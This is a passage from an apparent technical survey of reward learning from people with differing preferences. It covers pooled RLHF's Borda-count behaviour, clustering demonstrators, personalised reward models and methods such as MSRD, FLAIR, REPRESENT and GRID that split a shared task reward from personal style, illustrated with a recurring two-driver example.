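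Kim and colleagues take a different approach, which does not need a probability model of people's mistakes. For each demonstrator k, the engineer declares a number εₖ, an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. A candidate reward r survives only if, for every demonstrator,

[highest average reward possible under r] − [demonstrator k's average reward under r] ≤ εₖ

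The remaining rewards are called the feasible set. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can narrow to rewards under which a perfect demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, even if nobody in the data is close to perfect. The main condition is that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task for every badly wrong reward to be excluded by at least one person's limit.

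They tested this in a simulated 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that moved an agent to another square. In one version, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of perfect behaviour under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard maximum-entropy fit, which gave all the demonstrators the same β, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. A likelihood fit tends to give high reward to whatever people do often, and most of these demonstrators ignored most of the portals.

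The simulated demonstrators shared one correct reward but lacked different pieces of knowledge. With A and B, the outcome depends on the limits the engineer declares for how far each driver falls short of the best possible average. Kim and colleagues' theory uses rewards that are at least 0 and add up to 1, so A's rewards for the three gaps become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Under this reward, A falls short by 0.05 and B by 0.62. If the engineer declares a limit of 0.05 for both drivers, this rules out both A's reward and B's. The remaining rewards all put the values of a 1-second gap and a 3-second gap within 0.06 of each other, so they give a machine little reason to prefer either. If the engineer declares limits of 0.05 for A and 0.62 for B, these rule out B's reward but not A's.

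Declaring a limit of 0.62 for B means assuming that B may be a poor driver. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance. This approach may work for people with gaps in their knowledge, but it can't settle whether B is incompetent or cautious, because measuring performance already requires assuming a reward.

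### Pooling comparisons instead of demonstrations

Pooling has a different effect when people compare options in pairs. Developers often adapt chatbots to people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two responses, and the developers fit a reward model, a reward function for responses, to these choices. The standard model of these choices is the softmax rule with two options, where the reward of an option is called its utility, u. Developers usually combine the choices anonymously, so a single u has to represent everybody.

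In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators disagree, the fitted utility u ranks the options by Borda count, provided that all pairs come up equally often and data are unlimited. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks them.

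If A and B compare gaps in pairs, their answers split evenly on every pair, so the three gaps have the same Borda count. The average of their rewards is also the same for all three gaps, whereas the pooled fit to their driving that gave each gap its own number put 2 seconds last. A driver's choice among all three gaps mostly shows their favourite, while paired comparisons also show that each driver prefers 2 seconds to the gap they like least.

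Borda counts take little account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives college admissions advice to students, most of whom come from high-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility by reading about a grant for low-income students, and the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. The information is worth 3.2 units on average, but 80 per cent of comparisons go against it, so a chatbot trained on the fitted reward learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't consider this insensitivity always bad, since serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

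The ranking can also depend on which other options the annotators see. Suppose that three of five drivers get 4, 1 and 0 units from gaps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and that the other two get 0, 2 and 1. The 1-second gap has the highest average, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But everybody prefers 2 seconds to 3, so the 2-second gap wins 70 per cent of its comparisons while the 1-second gap wins 60 per cent, and the fitted utility puts 2 seconds first. If the annotators had not been shown the 3-second gap, 1 second would have beaten 2 seconds by 60 per cent to 40. The majority could also put 1 second first by lying, if all three of its members ranked 2 seconds last.

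Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals exist, and that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also show that pooling recovers this ranking when each annotator's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. Momentary inattention might roughly meet this condition, but personal style does not, because a driver who likes 1-second gaps more than average can be expected to like 3-second gaps less.

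Their partial remedy is to fit a distribution of utilities for each option instead of one number, so that a wide distribution indicates disagreement. They tried it on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and only 0.53 for the two combined. Developers can use a drop like this to detect that one reward is covering several, but not to identify which annotator holds which view.

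### Sorting people into types

To treat A and B differently, a system needs more than one reward and a way to decide which one applies. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues sort demonstrations into types and then run IRL on each type. In their task, a person refinishes the surface of a box while an industrial robot holds it, and different people want the box held in different positions.

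Fifteen people first demonstrated the task by specifying both their own actions and the robot's. A program then grouped the recorded sequences into types, describing each type by a table of how often one action follows another. It assigned each sequence to the type whose table made it most probable, recomputed the tables, and repeated both steps until the assignments stopped changing. The program found four types, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether it was tilted and lowered. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm then produced a reward for each type.

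When a new person arrives, the robot keeps a probability for each type and updates it as the person acts. The same calculation works for drivers. Suppose a new driver is equally likely to be like A or like B, and leaves a 1-second gap on the first drive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(like A) = (0.5 × 0.867) ÷ (0.5 × 0.867 + 0.5 × 0.016) = 0.98

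One drive is nearly enough to tell A from B. But if the gap is 2 seconds, the probability stays at 0.5, because A and B leave that gap equally often.

The update is misleading for a driver who fits neither type. Driver C always leaves a 2-second gap. After a hundred drives, the model still assigns equal probability to C being like A and C being like B, and still predicts a 2-second gap on only 12 per cent of C's drives. An engineer can find the problem by checking how improbable C's whole record is under the model, but not by looking only at the probabilities of the two types.

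Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their robot with new participants and analysed the results for 30 of them. Participants rated it as better at anticipating their actions than a robot they commanded themselves, and as more responsive than one whose types and rewards an expert had written by hand. They finished in 103 seconds on average, compared with 107 when giving commands and 111 with the expert's rewards, but these differences in time were not statistically significant.

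This is better evidence that a robot can adapt to types than evidence that people have styles. The experimenters told every participant to work from four different positions, and the best place for the box depended on where the person stood. The same participant could therefore be one type in one trial and another in the next.

### Learning the types and the rewards together

Sorting by behaviour has a weakness, because people with the same reward behave differently in different circumstances. A's actions on an empty motorway look nothing like A's actions in a traffic jam, and a program that compares actions might put them in separate types. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, instead group demonstrations by the rewards that would explain them. They use expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models in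 which some labels are missing:

1. Guess a reward for each type and the share of demonstrations that belong to it.
2. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that it came from each type.
3. Refit each type's reward by IRL, counting every demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewards stop changing.

Suppose nobody recorded who drove on each of the 2,000 drives, and the engineer starts with two equally common types whose weights on gap length are −0.5 and +0.5. Under this guess, a 1-second gap has a 73 per cent chance of coming from the type with the negative weight. Refitting moves the weights to −0.65 and +0.65. The next two rounds move them to ±0.85 and then ±1.08, and they eventually approach the true values of −2 and +2.

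The result depends on the starting guess. If both weights start at 0, every drive is equally likely to come from either type, so refitting leaves both weights at 0. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, reduce this risk by first sorting the demonstrations into clusters and starting EM from those clusters. They prove that this start is already close to the best set of rewards if the groups behave differently enough. In their experiments, it helped EM avoid poor solutions.

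EM recovered the two weights from anonymous drives only because the model assumed that reward rises or falls steadily with the gap. If each type can have any reward for each gap, a single pooled reward already reproduces the shares of 44, 12 and 44 per cent, and a second type can't improve the fit. The engineer then needs to know which drives belong to the same person, because the evidence for more than one reward is that each driver is consistent from day to day. If one of the two drivers is picked at random, two of that person's drives both have a 1-second gap 38 per cent of the time, whereas the pooled model predicts 0.441², or 19 per cent.

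### How many styles there are

Adding another type never worsens the best possible fit to the data, so the fit alone can't determine how many types to use. Nikolaidis and colleagues added types until one more no longer made the groups much tighter. An engineer can also hold back some of each person's drives and check whether another type improves the predictions of those drives.

Other methods infer the number of groups along with the rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, which gives a prior probability to every way of dividing demonstrations into groups. If demonstrations are added one at a time, each joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant α. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric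 Behavior Clustering* (2017) also leaves the number of groups open, and combines this with EM to reduce computation, since fitting each reward requires solving the decision problem many times.

The constant α affects how many groups the method finds. With one demonstration from each of 25 drivers, an α of 1 implies about 4 groups on average before anyone looks at the data, and an α of 5 implies about 9. Plentiful data from clearly different groups can override this expectation. But if drivers' weights are spread evenly between −2 and +2, there is no true number of groups to find. Ten groups would describe these drivers more finely than two, and the engineer would have to choose a number based on the accuracy needed and the data available.

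### A reward for each person

Instead of using types, one can fit each person's reward separately, but this takes much more data per person. For a driver like A, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 2.5 divided by the square root of the number of drives, or about 0.8 after 10 drives, 0.3 after 74 (roughly the number Ziebart and colleagues had for each taxi driver) and 0.08 after 1,000. These figures are for one weight, and the taxi model had 22. With very few drives, the fit can fail altogether. About one time in four, A's first ten drives will all have 1-second gaps, and then no finite weight fits best, just as no finite reward for tailgating did.

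*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstrator a separate reward but assumes that all the rewards are drawn from one population distribution, which the method also learns. The estimate of each person's reward then combines evidence from that person's behaviour with what is common in the population. One intended use was learning from several teachers who do the same task with different preferences.

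As a simple example, suppose that drivers' weights average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that one driver's own record gives an estimate of −2. If the engineer weights each source by its precision (one divided by the squared error), the combined estimate is −1.28 after 10 drives and −1.80 after 100. It starts closer to the population average and moves toward the driver's own estimate as drives accumulate.

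This helps typical people more than unusual ones. If B, whose weight is +2, joins the same population, the estimate after 10 drives is about −0.15, which has the wrong sign even though B has left long gaps nearly every time. After 100 drives it is +1.40. The estimate would approach B's true weight much sooner if the engineer described the population as two clusters instead of one bell curve.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their method on simulated demonstrators, with only one 50-step demonstration from each. With 20 demonstrators, policies based on a separate reward for each demonstrator had lower loss than policies from a model that assumed one shared reward. The advantage grew as they added demonstrators, because their method learned the population better while the shared-reward model slowly got worse. The simulation favoured their method because it drew the true rewards from the kind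 of population the method assumes.

Fitting separate rewards can also mean learning the same preference more than once. A and B both avoid tailgating, but if an engineer fits their rewards independently, neither driver's log helps to estimate how much the other dislikes it. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses one neural network to turn states into features for everyone, and a smaller network for each type to turn those features into rewards. The model has no reward common to all types, whereas methods such as MSRD add a personal reward to a common one.

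### Personalised reward models for chatbots

The largest recent effort to learn individual rewards concerns chatbots. Most people give a chatbot too little feedback to train a separate reward model for each of them, so developers train one model on many users and give it some information about each. In variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a neural network compresses a few of a user's past comparisons into a short list of numbers. The reward model receives this list along with each response, so the same response can score differently for different users. The numbers serve as a type, but they can vary continuously, and nobody has to decide how many types exist.

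Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested how well reward models predict individual preferences. They used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the user's recorded criteria and another designed to avoid them. Human raters gave the matching answers about 4.9 out of 5 on those criteria and the others about 1.5. A reward model was correct if it ranked the matching answer higher, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

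| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| Variational preference learning | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| Ordinary pooled model | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |

The first three rows are general language models from late 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The other three are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller model. SynthesizeMe, a 2025 method, writes a description of the user's persona and adds it to the prompt. Variational preference learning clearly beat the ordinary pooled model on two of the three subjects, while SynthesizeMe was only slightly better than the pooled model.

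These scores don't fairly measure how well the methods could learn a person's tastes. The benchmark has one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several choices by the same person. In the main test, the reward models were not given the user's history, so a score of 76 per cent shows how often a model relying on general preferences picks the answer that suits a particular user. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance scores to overlap between personal criteria and preferences that most people share. The answers also differed in general quality. Raters gave the answers that suited the user about 4.9 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6. The best-scoring model, Gemini-3-Flash, had also written all the answers.

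When Ma and colleagues added each user's past questions directly to the reward models' prompts, accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of what the user probably wanted from the present answer. With that list, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. The history therefore contained useful information about the user, but the reward models could not extract it by themselves.

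## A shared task reward with a personal addition

Fitting A's and B's rewards separately means learning their shared dislike of tailgating twice, while pooling their drives loses the gap that each of them prefers. A third approach gives every demonstrator the sum of a common reward and a personal one:

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

R₀ is the task reward, which is the same for everyone who does the task. Sᵢ is the personal reward of demonstrator i, or of everyone who shares style i, and αᵢ sets how much it counts. With α at 1, one way to write A's and B's rewards in this form is to use their average as the task reward:

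| Option | Task reward | A's personal reward | B's personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 second | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 2 | −2 | 2 |

A machine that has only the task reward avoids tailgating but has no preference among larger gaps. With A's personal reward added, it leaves a 1-second gap. For a new driver, such as C, the machine already has the task reward, so it only has to learn C's preferred gap from C's drives.

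Writing each person's reward as a sum excludes nothing, because Sᵢ can make up the difference for any R₀. The model rules something out only because it also assumes that people put the task first. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, take this to mean that every demonstration, whatever its style, is nearly optimal under the task reward. Their example is tennis, where all players want to win but some rush to the net after serving and others wait to counter-attack. A and B satisfy the premise because each gets almost exactly 2 units of task reward per drive, the most available, but the driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator who hit cars on purpose does not.

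Chen and colleagues trace styles to players' skills and the rules of thumb people use when the best play is too hard to work out. Their personal reward may therefore reflect skill and habit as well as taste.

### Multi-Style Reward Distillation

Chen and colleagues call their method Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD). It builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The policy tries to imitate the demonstrations. The discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from a demonstration and not from the policy:

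D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) ÷ [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

Here π is the policy and f is the learned reward. Training raises f on actions that the demonstrators take more often than the policy does, and then shifts the policy toward actions with a high f. It ends when the discriminator can do no better than D = ½ for every action, which means that exp(f) equals each action's probability. For A's single choice of gap, f is then log 0.867 = −0.14 for 1 second, −2.14 for 2 seconds and −4.14 for 3. Each extra second lowers f by 2 units, as in A's true reward.

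MSRD has one policy for each style. Each style's f is the sum of the output of a neural network for R₀, which all the styles share, and that of a second network for Sᵢ. The engineer has to label every demonstration with its style and choose the weights αᵢ in advance. Training takes the styles in turn:

1. Run style i's policy and record what it does.
2. Draw an equal number of demonstrations of style i.
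3. Adjust R₀ and Sᵢ so that the discriminator separates the two sets better, while paying a penalty of αᵢ times the average size of Sᵢ.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning under R₀ + αᵢSᵢ.

Every style's demonstrations adjust R₀, but only style i's demonstrations adjust Sᵢ. Because the penalty applies to Sᵢ and not to R₀, training tends to put whatever the styles have in common into R₀.

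The penalty averages over the actions that the policies take, so for A and B it favors a task reward that wrongly puts 2 seconds last, as the pooled reward with a number for each gap did. Under the split in the table, A's average penalty is 0.867 × 2 + 0.016 × 2, or 1.77, and B's is the same. If the task reward for the three gaps is 4, 2 and 4 instead, A's personal reward is 0, 0 and −4. Its average size is then only 0.016 × 4, or 0.06, because A hardly ever leaves 3 seconds. No split that reproduces both drivers exactly has a smaller total penalty.

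The penalty also does little to put the dislike of tailgating into the task reward, because once neither policy tailgates, the personal rewards for tailgating can take almost any value while barely increasing the penalty.

### Tests on simulated styles

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD on two simulated tasks whose true reward they knew. In one, a cart has to balance a pole, and the reward falls as the pole tilts. In the other, a one-legged robot called the hopper has to move forward, and the reward is its speed. They used 20 styles of balancing, most of which held the pole at a characteristic angle, and two styles of moving, a hop and a crawl. They then scored test runs of varying quality with both the true reward and the learned one.

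On the pole, MSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward, compared with 0.51 for a single AIRL reward fitted to all the demonstrations. On the hopper, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89. Chen and colleagues explain that the single reward fitted some styles too closely and mixed their preferences into its estimate of the task reward.

The evidence for the personal rewards is weaker. Over the 20 balancing styles, their average correlation with the true style preferences was 0.779, compared with 0.635 for an AIRL reward fitted to each style alone. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.043), which ignores differences in the unexpected direction, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.086. When Chen and colleagues scored every style's run with every personal reward, 16 of the 20 rewards gave the highest score to their own style.

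Algorithms rather than people produced all these styles. One of the algorithms, Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), trains a classifier to guess the style from the state and rewards the agent for being recognisable, though few people choose how to drive for that reason. With 20 equally likely styles, the agent gets log 20, or 3.0, for a step that identifies the style with certainty and 0 for a step that gives no clue. Chen and colleagues added this reward to the true task reward using the formula that MSRD assumes, R₀ + αᵢSᵢ. The good correlations are therefore evidence that MSRD can separate the two parts of a reward that has this form, but not that a person's reward has it.

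### Adding styles over time

MSRD needs all the demonstrations and their labels at the start, but a household robot would meet its users one at a time. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) introduced DMSRD, which removes both requirements. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) developed DMSRD into FLAIR.

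Both methods first try to model a new demonstration as a mixture of known styles. A mixture is a policy whose action is a weighted average of the known policies' actions. In the FLAIR paper's example, the robot has learned a topspin and a slice, and a third user's push stroke is roughly a blend of the two. The program tries random weights and measures how far the states each mixture visits are from those in the demonstration. If the best mixture is close enough, the program keeps it and adds no new style. Otherwise, it trains a new policy and personal reward on the demonstration and adds them if they fit better than the mixture.

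A mixture can also describe driver C, who always leaves a gap of 2 seconds and fitted neither type, because averaging A's and B's actions in equal parts gives a gap of about 2 seconds.

The mixture weights also help to train the personal rewards, through a rule called between-class discrimination. If a demonstration has weight w on style j, the exponential of its total reward under Sⱼ should be w times that of the demonstration that defined style j. With w = ½, the total should be lower by log 2, or 0.69. The rule assumes that a weight of ½ in a mix of actions means half the probability, which need not be true. Under A's personal reward in the table, a 2-second gap scores 2 units less than a 1-second gap, so applying the rule to C would move A's personal reward away from its true values.

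On ten simulated demonstrations of each task, DMSRD's task reward had a correlation with the true reward of 0.953 for balancing a pole and 0.614 for landing a spacecraft. Jayanthi and colleagues also tested MSRD and the pooled AIRL reward on the spacecraft task, where their correlations were 0.586 and 0.502. FLAIR's correlation for a walking robot was 0.582. The spacecraft and walking-robot correlations are much lower than MSRD's original 0.998. Chen and colleagues explain that they let failed runs continue to the time limit in the FLAIR experiments, and that the large penalties that built up made a high correlation harder to achieve. On these tasks, the shared reward matches the true reward only roughly, though it is still modestly better than a pooled reward.

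Neither method reliably finds the number of styles that produced the data. Chen and colleagues generated 100 demonstrations of each task from five base policies and random mixtures of them, and FLAIR found 17 styles for the pole, 10 for the spacecraft and 6 for the walking robot. The order in which users arrive also matters. If the first few have similar styles, FLAIR may include their shared preferences in the task reward, so Chen and colleagues suggest training it on a varied set of demonstrations before deployment.

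### When nobody does the task well

It is a strong assumption that ordinary users are all nearly optimal. If all the demonstrators make the same mistakes, a method that extracts what they have in common will include those mistakes in the task reward. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) addresses this with REPRESENT, which assumes that random noise makes behaviour worse instead of assuming that demonstrations are good.

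REPRESENT takes each style's demonstrations separately at first. It uses a version of AIRL to fit a provisional reward and policy, then runs the policy again and again while replacing more and more of its control with random actions. This produces a graded series of runs, from about as good as the demonstrator to very bad. The program scores the runs with the provisional reward and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

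σ(η) = c ÷ [1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))] + y₀

where η is the amount of noise and the other letters are fitted constants. The curve smooths out errors in the provisional reward. Finally, the program trains a shared network for R₀ and a personal network for each style by minimising three losses together:

- The first is the squared difference between a run's total reward, R₀ plus Sᵢ, and the value of the curve at that run's noise level.
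- The second is the size of Sᵢ, as in MSRD.
- The third is a version of between-class discrimination, which keeps the styles' rewards distinct.

A reward that explains why noisy runs are worse than the demonstrations may also rank some behaviour above the demonstrations. A policy trained on that reward can then outperform the people who gave the demonstrations.

Xue and colleagues stopped DIAYN's training early to produce poor demonstrations in two styles for each of three simulated tasks. The table gives the correlation between the learned and true task rewards, averaged over five runs. SSRR and D-REX, earlier methods for learning from poor demonstrations, each fit one reward to both styles.

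| Method | Hopper | Running robot | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPRESENT | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.999 |
| MSRD | 0.551 | 0.709 | −0.303 |
| SSRR | 0.578 | 0.821 | −0.269 |
| D-REX | 0.649 | 0.779 | −0.393 |

MSRD's correlation of −0.303 has a standard deviation of 0.750, so its task reward varied widely between runs and was not consistently backwards. On the hopper, its correlation was 0.943 in the original study, where the demonstrators were good, and 0.551 here. The two studies used different simulated demonstrators and test runs, but a drop of this size suggests that MSRD depends heavily on its premise.

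Policies trained on REPRESENT's task reward also did better than the demonstrators. On the hopper, they earned an average true reward of 1,692, compared with 1,393 for the demonstrators. But a policy trained on the task reward plus the second style's personal reward earned 2,893. Adding a style should not improve performance that much if the task reward contains everything that matters for the task, so the personal reward probably included some of what makes for good hopping. When Xue and colleagues removed the penalty on the size of Sᵢ, the task-only policy improved to 1,785 and the policy with the second style fell to 2,269, so the penalty did not simply move useful information into the shared part.

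Adding noise to driver A's demonstrations doesn't separate mistakes from style. The noise makes A's car tailgate more often and also leave more 3-second gaps, and both changes lower the score under a reward fitted to A. Only the comparison with driver B can show that tailgating is bad for the task, while 3-second gaps merely differ from A's style.

### A deliberately small personal network

The newest of these methods, General Reward Inference and Disentanglement (GRID), has a broader aim. *Do as the Romans Do* (Chang, Kyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for populations whose members want different things but share some norms, such as pedestrians who cross a junction in different directions but all obey the signal. GRID is meant to infer the shared part of their rewards so that a new agent can learn it before it has any goal of its own. The paper's general reward corresponds to R₀, and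 its specific reward to Sᵢ.

GRID does not start from behaviour. For each agent it takes records of a situation, an action and the reward that the agent received, so somebody must already know that reward or have inferred it. The problem that remains is to divide the known total in two. One network computes R₀ from the situation and action. A second network computes the personal part from the same inputs and a personal embedding, which is a short list of numbers for each agent. Three losses train the system:

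- The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the known reward and the sum of the two parts.
- The embedding loss measures how badly a further network recovers an agent's list of numbers from the situation, the action and the predicted reward. It makes the list reflect how that agent differs from others.
- The emphasis loss is −exp(R₀) ÷ [exp(R₀) + exp(Sᵢ)], which falls as R₀ grows relative to Sᵢ. It makes the shared part account for as much of the total as possible.

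The personal network is also much smaller than the shared one. In the simplest experiment its layers had 4 units, compared with 1,024.

That experiment used three invented rewards, cos(x) + x, cos(x) and cos(x) − x. GRID put the wave, cos(x), in the shared part and the straight lines in the personal parts, as intended. Chang and colleagues then gave the personal network 1,024 units and removed the emphasis loss. The shared reward became zero everywhere, and the personal network reproduced each agent's whole reward. When they restored the emphasis loss but kept the large network, part of the wave appeared in both the shared and personal rewards. All three versions used the same data, so the division depended on the constraints the designers chose. Those constraints suited this case because the true personal parts were simpler than the shared one. If people agreed on something simple and differed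 in complicated ways, a tiny network might be unable to describe their differences.

Adding 1 to R₀ everywhere and subtracting 1 from Sᵢ lowers the emphasis loss, even though their sum stays the same. Chang and colleagues note that such a constant offset can change behaviour when an agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. For example, if every step carries an extra −1, a car can score better by crashing early. They rescale the shared reward to run from −1 to 1 before training a policy on it, which sets the zero point by convention.

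The main test of GRID used a four-lane driving simulator. Three agents shared a reward for going fast and not crashing, and each preferred a different lane. A policy trained on GRID's shared reward earned 34.7 units of the true shared reward, compared with 29.8 for direct imitation of the three agents and 28.8 for a pooled AIRL reward. The GRID policy lasted 37.9 steps on average, compared with 33.0 for the original agents. It also used the lanes fairly evenly, while the other two methods favoured the middle of the three preferred lanes.

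The comparison is unfair because GRID was given each agent's reward, while the other methods had only the agents' behaviour. Another result makes the benefit of the split look smaller. Chang and colleagues trained each policy further to prefer the fourth lane, and included an agent that had previously learned to prefer the first. That agent then earned 34.0 (standard error 1.6), and GRID's policy earned 34.9 (standard error 1.0). GRID's policy spent more time in the fourth lane, but an agent with one definite wrong preference was nearly as good a starting point as an agent with none.

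A related method represents the shared part as hard constraints that everyone obeys. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a program that infers these constraints while grouping unlabelled demonstrations and fitting personal reward weights to each group. For A and B, the ban on tailgating would be a constraint and the weight on gap length would be personal.

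### Separating altruism from a person's other rewards

For one kind of addition there is a proof that behaviour can determine the split. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents who care about each other:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × [average of the other group members' own rewards]

Here rᵢ is what agent i wants for itself. The altruism level λᵢ is 0 for an egoist, positive for someone who likes others to do well and negative for someone who likes them to do badly.

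Suppose one cook keeps handing onions to another. The first may like handling onions, or may want to please the second, who enjoys cooking them. Watching this pair for longer won't show which, but watching the first cook with a new partner may. If the first cook stops when paired with someone who doesn't enjoy cooking, the motive was probably altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove more generally that if every agent appears in two groups and behaves differently enough in them, the groups' behaviour determines each agent's altruism level exactly and its own reward up to a constant. Forming these groups requires only one more agent than a group can hold.

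The proof assumes that the agents know each other's rewards, are equally altruistic towards everyone, and respond to each other according to the softmax rule with a known amount of randomness. Villin and Dimitrakakis's preferred algorithm relaxes the last assumption. It estimates each group's policies from the data and then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly stable.

In random three-player games, with errors scaled so that guessing would score 1, this algorithm's error for altruism was 0.024 when it was given data from four different groups and 0.352 when it was given data from only one. Another of their algorithms had an error of 0.059 with a single group, so several groups are not always necessary, but that algorithm was less reliable in four-player games.

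In a simulated kitchen, Villin and Dimitrakakis had three slightly spiteful cooks work in pairs while an algorithm inferred what each wanted. They then replaced one cook with a machine that used the inferred rewards with a new, chosen level of altruism. With their method, the remaining cook fared about as well as with a machine that knew the true rewards. With an earlier method that did not properly separate the task reward from the cooks' altruism, raising the machine's intended altruism did not help the remaining cook and sometimes made things worse. An error in this separation may do no harm while a machine copies the original behaviour, but it matters when the machine changes the weight on one part, as it would by keeping the task reward and dropping the style.

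The proof works because changing the partner changes only the altruistic part of the reward. Nothing similar separates task from style in MSRD's data, since A's preference in gaps affects every drive to work. The closest equivalent would be to watch A do several different tasks. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Amin and others that does this to find a preference a person has across all tasks, but the observer must already know each task's reward.

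### Tests with people

All the results above come from simulated agents. The first human demonstrations for MSRD came from ten graduate students, who moved a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls from an automatic feeder. Chen and colleagues assigned each stroke (a push, a slice or a topspin), showed the students a video of it, and kept only recordings in which the student returned the ball and the movement closely resembled the assigned stroke. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot returned 83 per cent of balls overall and 90 per cent with the topspin stroke. The learned task reward averaged 1.48 on successful demonstrations and 1.28 on copies altered so that the ball missed.

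These results are good evidence that MSRD can learn three strokes from human movements and distinguish returns from misses. They are very little evidence about personal style, because every student was instructed to play all three strokes. The differences between "styles" were therefore differences between instructions, and any real differences between the students counted as variation within a stroke.

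In the FLAIR study, Chen and colleagues taught 28 students four strokes, then asked each to demonstrate a preferred stroke five times. The robot had already learned the four basic strokes from someone else, and the program chose whichever of 20 ready-made mixtures of these was closest to each student's demonstration. The students later returned to rate the robot, which played its policies in random order so that they wouldn't know which was which.

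| Robot's policy | Matches my style (24–120) | Does the task (16–80) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 96.6 | 66.9 |
| Least similar mixture | 70.3 | 59.5 |
| Trained on the student's demonstrations alone | 90.0 | 56.6 |

People could evidently recognise a stroke like their own. But the robot in this test learned by imitation, without any shared or personal reward. Five strokes in one session also can't show that a preference is stable.

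REPRESENT's only human data came from its experimenters, who steered a simulated robot arm by keyboard to move a kettle. They either pushed the kettle's body or held its handle, and these two techniques were again part of the design. The policy trained on the task reward left the kettle closer to its target than the demonstrations did.

The best data on naturally occurring differences come from NASA. In *DROID*, Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected routes that 37 human planners had drawn for the Curiosity rover over 154 Martian days. The researchers compared the routes on nine features, such as roughness and slope, and found significant differences between seven of the 666 possible pairs of planners. One planner was in five of those seven pairs. With only two to five days per planner, the test would miss many real differences. It could also find false ones, because the planners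 worked on different days and therefore on different ground. Jayanthi and colleagues attribute the variation to both terrain and strategy.

The DROID method divides both the reward and the long-run values of actions into a common and a personal part, and treats each planner as a separate style. On days held back from training, its routes ended an average of 0.28 map units from the planner's goal, compared with 3.88 for a single pooled reward and 5.95 for a separate reward for each planner. A version of MSRD that divided only the reward did worst of the four, at 7.46. Dividing the reward alone therefore did not help routes reach the goal on new terrain, and DROID's advantage seems to depend on sharing the values as well.

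In one example from Jayanthi and colleagues, the task reward was highest near the goal and the personal reward was highest near the planner's chosen midpoint. This division is plausible, but it can't be checked because nobody knows the planners' true rewards. The planner might have chosen the midpoint because it was the only safe way round a patch of rocks, in which case it was part of the task.

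## What decides which part counts as the task

The rover planner's midpoint may have been part of the task or part of the planner's style, and more routes from the same planners would not have shown which. Even if an observer knew everyone's total reward exactly, the model Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ would not determine how to divide it between the task reward R₀ and the style term αᵢSᵢ.

### Splits that no data can tell apart

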